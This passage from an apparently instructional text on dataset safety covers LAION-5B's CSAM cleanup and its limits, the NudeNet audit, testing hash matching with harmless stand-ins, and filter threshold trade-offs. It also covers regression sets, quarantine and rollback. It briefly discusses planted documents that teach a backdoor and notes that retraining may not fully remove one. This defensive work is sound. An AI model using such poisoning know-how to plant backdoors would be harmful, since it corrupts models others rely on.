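The three counts add up to 2,861, so some entries presumably matched more than one list. LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on links to material that its partners knew about, because many of the links were probably dead.

That claim is too strong. LAION matched exact files, so a resized copy of a known image would not match. About 1,400 of Stanford's hashes matched nothing, and LAION doesn't explain why. Schuhmann and colleagues had also written that they did not save the raw data, so LAION probably had no hash for an image whose link died before 2023.

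If LAION had published a version with only the 2,236 links removed, anyone with an old copy could have found those links by comparing the two. LAION therefore removed many more entries at the same time. For the "research" version, it deleted 65 million entries that had both a high score for sexual content and suspicious words in the text. For the "research-safe" version, it used a lower cut-off and deleted 176 million. Even in the smaller group, only about one in 29,000 removed entries had matched a hash.

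Removing so many entries probably also eliminated some abuse images that the hashes had missed. But LAION chose the research version's cut-off based on the scores of known matches. Stanford's list included 92 samples that scored below the cut-off, which LAION needed hashes to remove. Unknown abuse images with similar scores could still be in that version.

Re-LAION-5B has 5.53 billion entries, about 320 million fewer than the original's 5.85 billion, but the removals LAION reported account for at most 176 million of that drop. LAION could have explained the rest, without identifying any link, by publishing a count of removals by reason.

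### What the repair could not reach

LAION could not clean other people's copies, so it urged users to move to the new version or to delete every entry in their copy that the new version lacked. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford researchers also advised people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete those sets or have the material cleaned. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that no central authority hosts the images, which makes such datasets hard to clean or withdraw.

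Rebuilding the dataset also didn't change the models already trained on it. Developers had used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, and Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of other models from it. He recommended withdrawing those without safety measures. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reported that Runway, which had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, later removed it from Hugging Face. The removal didn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

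Retraining on a dataset without known CSAM might not be enough either, because a model can combine what it learned from separate, lawful images. Thiel therefore suggested larger changes, such as removing explicit images or images of children from future datasets.

Removing all images of children would be difficult. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested more than 20 ways of detecting children in ordinary image datasets. The best method caught 93.9% of the images with children and wrongly flagged 35.0% of the images without them. In a dataset of billions, it would miss millions of images of children.

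### Audits and repairs since 2025

In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) audited NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that C3P knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material involving minors. That is about one in 1,000, compared with one in 2.6 million for the hash matches in LAION-5B. The audit did not search for material C3P didn't already know about.

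C3P sent a removal notice to the website that had offered the dataset since 2019, and the site no longer provides the images. But removing them doesn't change a classifier already trained on the dataset. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier.

A repair to one dataset can also change later ones. *MONET* (2026) describes a collection of images and captions that kept only those LAION images also in the research-safe version. This removed 1.29 million images. The researchers then deleted another 1.19 million that at least one of three classifiers flagged. Finally, they inspected the 100 closest neighbours of a few known explicit images and found nothing more. That check covers only images similar to the chosen examples, but it is a useful test of whether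 the filters missed a whole group.

### Testing a matching system with harmless pictures

A red team can't seed a test with abuse images, because it can't lawfully hold or search for them and each copy harms the person shown. A few organisations have special permission. The IWF, for example, has an agreement with British prosecutors that lets its staff view and hold such material for their work.

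The team can still test a matching system with harmless pictures, because the system compares digital fingerprints, called hashes, and doesn't interpret what a picture shows. The team photographs garden sheds and toasters, puts the hashes of some pictures on a separate test list, and runs all the pictures through the system.

| Test picture | Correct result | What an error would suggest |
|---|---|---|
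| Exact copy of a listed picture | Match | The system didn't load the list, or computes hashes differently |
| Listed picture saved at a smaller size | Match on the perceptual hash only | The perceptual matching is too strict |
| Another photograph of the same shed | No match | The perceptual matching is too loose |
| Unrelated picture | No match | The list or the software has a fault |
| Listed picture behind a dead link | Logged as unchecked | The system treats missing images as safe |

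The team should also check that, after a match, the record stays out of the dataset, access to it closes, and the responsible person gets an alert. If an outside service runs the matching, its operator has to add the test hashes.

Harmless pictures can't show whether the real list is complete or whether a classifier would recognise new abuse material, so an authorised organisation has to test both. For experiments on trained models, Creţu and colleagues used "child wearing glasses" as a harmless stand-in for the illegal combination. Results with a stand-in may not carry over exactly, because a model may produce one combination more easily than another.

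### From a miss to its cause

To repair a pipeline, the team traces each miss to the earliest stage that had enough information to catch it. For the tree-wash comment, that stage is text extraction, because later stages can't tell the comment from the article. For LAION-5B, it was the download, when the software had the image file and could have compared its hash with a list.

The log shows the score and the decision at each stage. The team then looks for one of four faults.

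| Fault | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A blocklist has "bumpkin" but the filter ignores the plural | Match both forms |
| Threshold | A harmful page scores 0.48 and the cut-off is 0.50 | Lower the cut-off after measuring the cost |
| Missing check | No stage compares images with known hashes | Add the comparison |
| Trusted source | The pipeline skips filters for an encyclopedia, and an attacker has falsified the address | Check the address against the crawl archive |

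Repairing a filter can create a new fault. If the filter misses the plural of a listed term, for example, a developer might match any word that contains the term. Creţu and colleagues tried this kind of matching on captions and found that it flagged "celebration" because the word contains "brat". A team that adds such a rule therefore has to test it on the clean counterparts of the toxic records as well.

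A pipeline can miss an injected record even when every stage works as designed. If no stage can check whether the tree wash exists, changing a threshold would only remove other documents. The team has to add an outside source of facts, limit what strangers can contribute, or accept the risk and record it.

### A stricter threshold on a billion documents

In this invented example, a dataset has a billion documents, of which one million are harmful. The current filter misses 10% of the harmful documents and wrongly removes 1% of the good ones. A stricter threshold would cut the miss rate to 4% but raise the false-positive rate to 5%.

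The stricter filter would catch 60,000 more harmful documents but also remove about 40 million more good ones, or about 666 for each additional harmful one caught. Fewer than 2% of its 50.9 million flags would be correct.

A second review stage could recover some of the good documents that were flagged. At one minute each, people would need about 500 working years to review all 50.9 million flagged documents, so the second stage would have to be a model that is slower but more accurate than the first stage. Creţu and colleagues' best detector took 0.17 seconds per image, and at that speed one graphics processor would need about 100 days to check the flagged documents.

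Suppose this model restores 90% of the wrongly flagged documents but also 5% of the harmful ones. The team could use it on every flagged document, or only on the 40 million that the old threshold would have kept.

| Design | Harmful documents kept | Good documents removed | Documents for second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | 100,000 | 10.0 million | None |
| Stricter threshold | 40,000 | 50.0 million | None |
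| Stricter, second review of every flag | 88,000 | 5.0 million | 50.9 million |
| Stricter, second review of new flags only | 43,000 | 14.0 million | 40.0 million |

Reviewing every flag saves the most good documents but loses most of the improvement in safety, because the second model's mistakes let 48,000 harmful documents back in. Reviewing only the new flags keeps nearly all of the improvement. But the documents near the cut-off may be harder to judge, so the team would need to measure the second model's error rates on them separately.

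The best design depends on the harm. For ordinary insults, removing another 60,000 harmful pages may not justify losing tens of millions of good ones, especially if the losses fall mostly on a few groups of writers. For planted documents that all teach the same backdoor, even 40,000 left in the data would be far too many.

Researchers already choose thresholds this way. *GEM* (2026) describes using a NudeNet detector at a threshold of 0.6 to count unsafe images, but at 0.2 to decide what to black out in the paper's illustrations, where covering too much does little harm. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports using a threshold of 0.8 because lower ones gave too many false positives.

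### Regression sets and new records

After a repair, the team reruns its regression set, which contains the bad records from earlier tests, to check that the change works and that no old fault has returned. The set should list each record with its clean counterpart, the expected result and the stage that should produce that result. If a new length rule removes an abusive record before it reaches the toxicity filter, the pipeline still rejects the record, but the record no longer tests that filter.

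The regression set must use harmless stand-ins in place of illegal images. Other material in the set needs the same isolation as any set of seeds, because the set collects everything that has got past the filters.

Passing the regression set doesn't show that a repair works on other records. Suppose 40 known records recommend the invented tree wash, and a developer blocks its name. The rule catches all 40, but if the team writes 40 new records about an invented fertiliser, it will miss every one.

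The new records should therefore come from people who haven't seen the repair, and in a later round from people who know it in detail. The test also needs enough records. If a change is supposed to cut misses from 10% to 4%, misses in a test with 50 seeded records should fall from about five to two. But a filter that still missed 10% would have an 11% chance of missing two or fewer. With 500 seeded records, misses should fall from about 50 to 20, and a filter that still missed 10% would almost never miss so few.

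Once the team has used the new records to adjust the filter, those records belong in the regression set, and the team needs another fresh set to test the next repair.

### Quarantine, versions and rollback

Quarantine keeps suspect records out of training without deleting them. The team moves them to a separate store with restricted access, records why, and sets a date for a decision. It can then restore any good records that a filter flagged by mistake, and it still has the evidence if an attack turns out to be real. Suspected CSAM is an exception, because an ordinary team can't keep it for later review and has to follow the law and the authorities' instructions. In LAION's case, the Hamburg data protection commissioner said that such data must be deleted immediately.

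The team should also keep the set of documents from before it removed duplicates, so that it can restore the original page if the surviving copy turns out to be altered.

Each release of a dataset needs a version number, a hash, the settings of every filter and a count of the records removed for each reason. Each model needs a record of the dataset version it was trained on. Without these records, a team that finds 300 poisoned documents can't tell which models were trained on them. LAION did not originally plan to update LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they would only remove specific samples on request.

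Rollback means returning to the last version without the fault. It works well when the fault is recent, such as a filter update that accidentally admitted a million documents. It could not help LAION, because the links had been in LAION-5B from the start. The older LAION-400M had gone through the same kind of filter, and LAION took it offline too.

Rolling back a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. If the developer saved copies of a model during training and knows when the model was trained on each document, it can resume from a copy made before the model saw the bad data. Otherwise it has to retrain from the beginning or try to suppress the effect with further training, which may not remove a backdoor completely.
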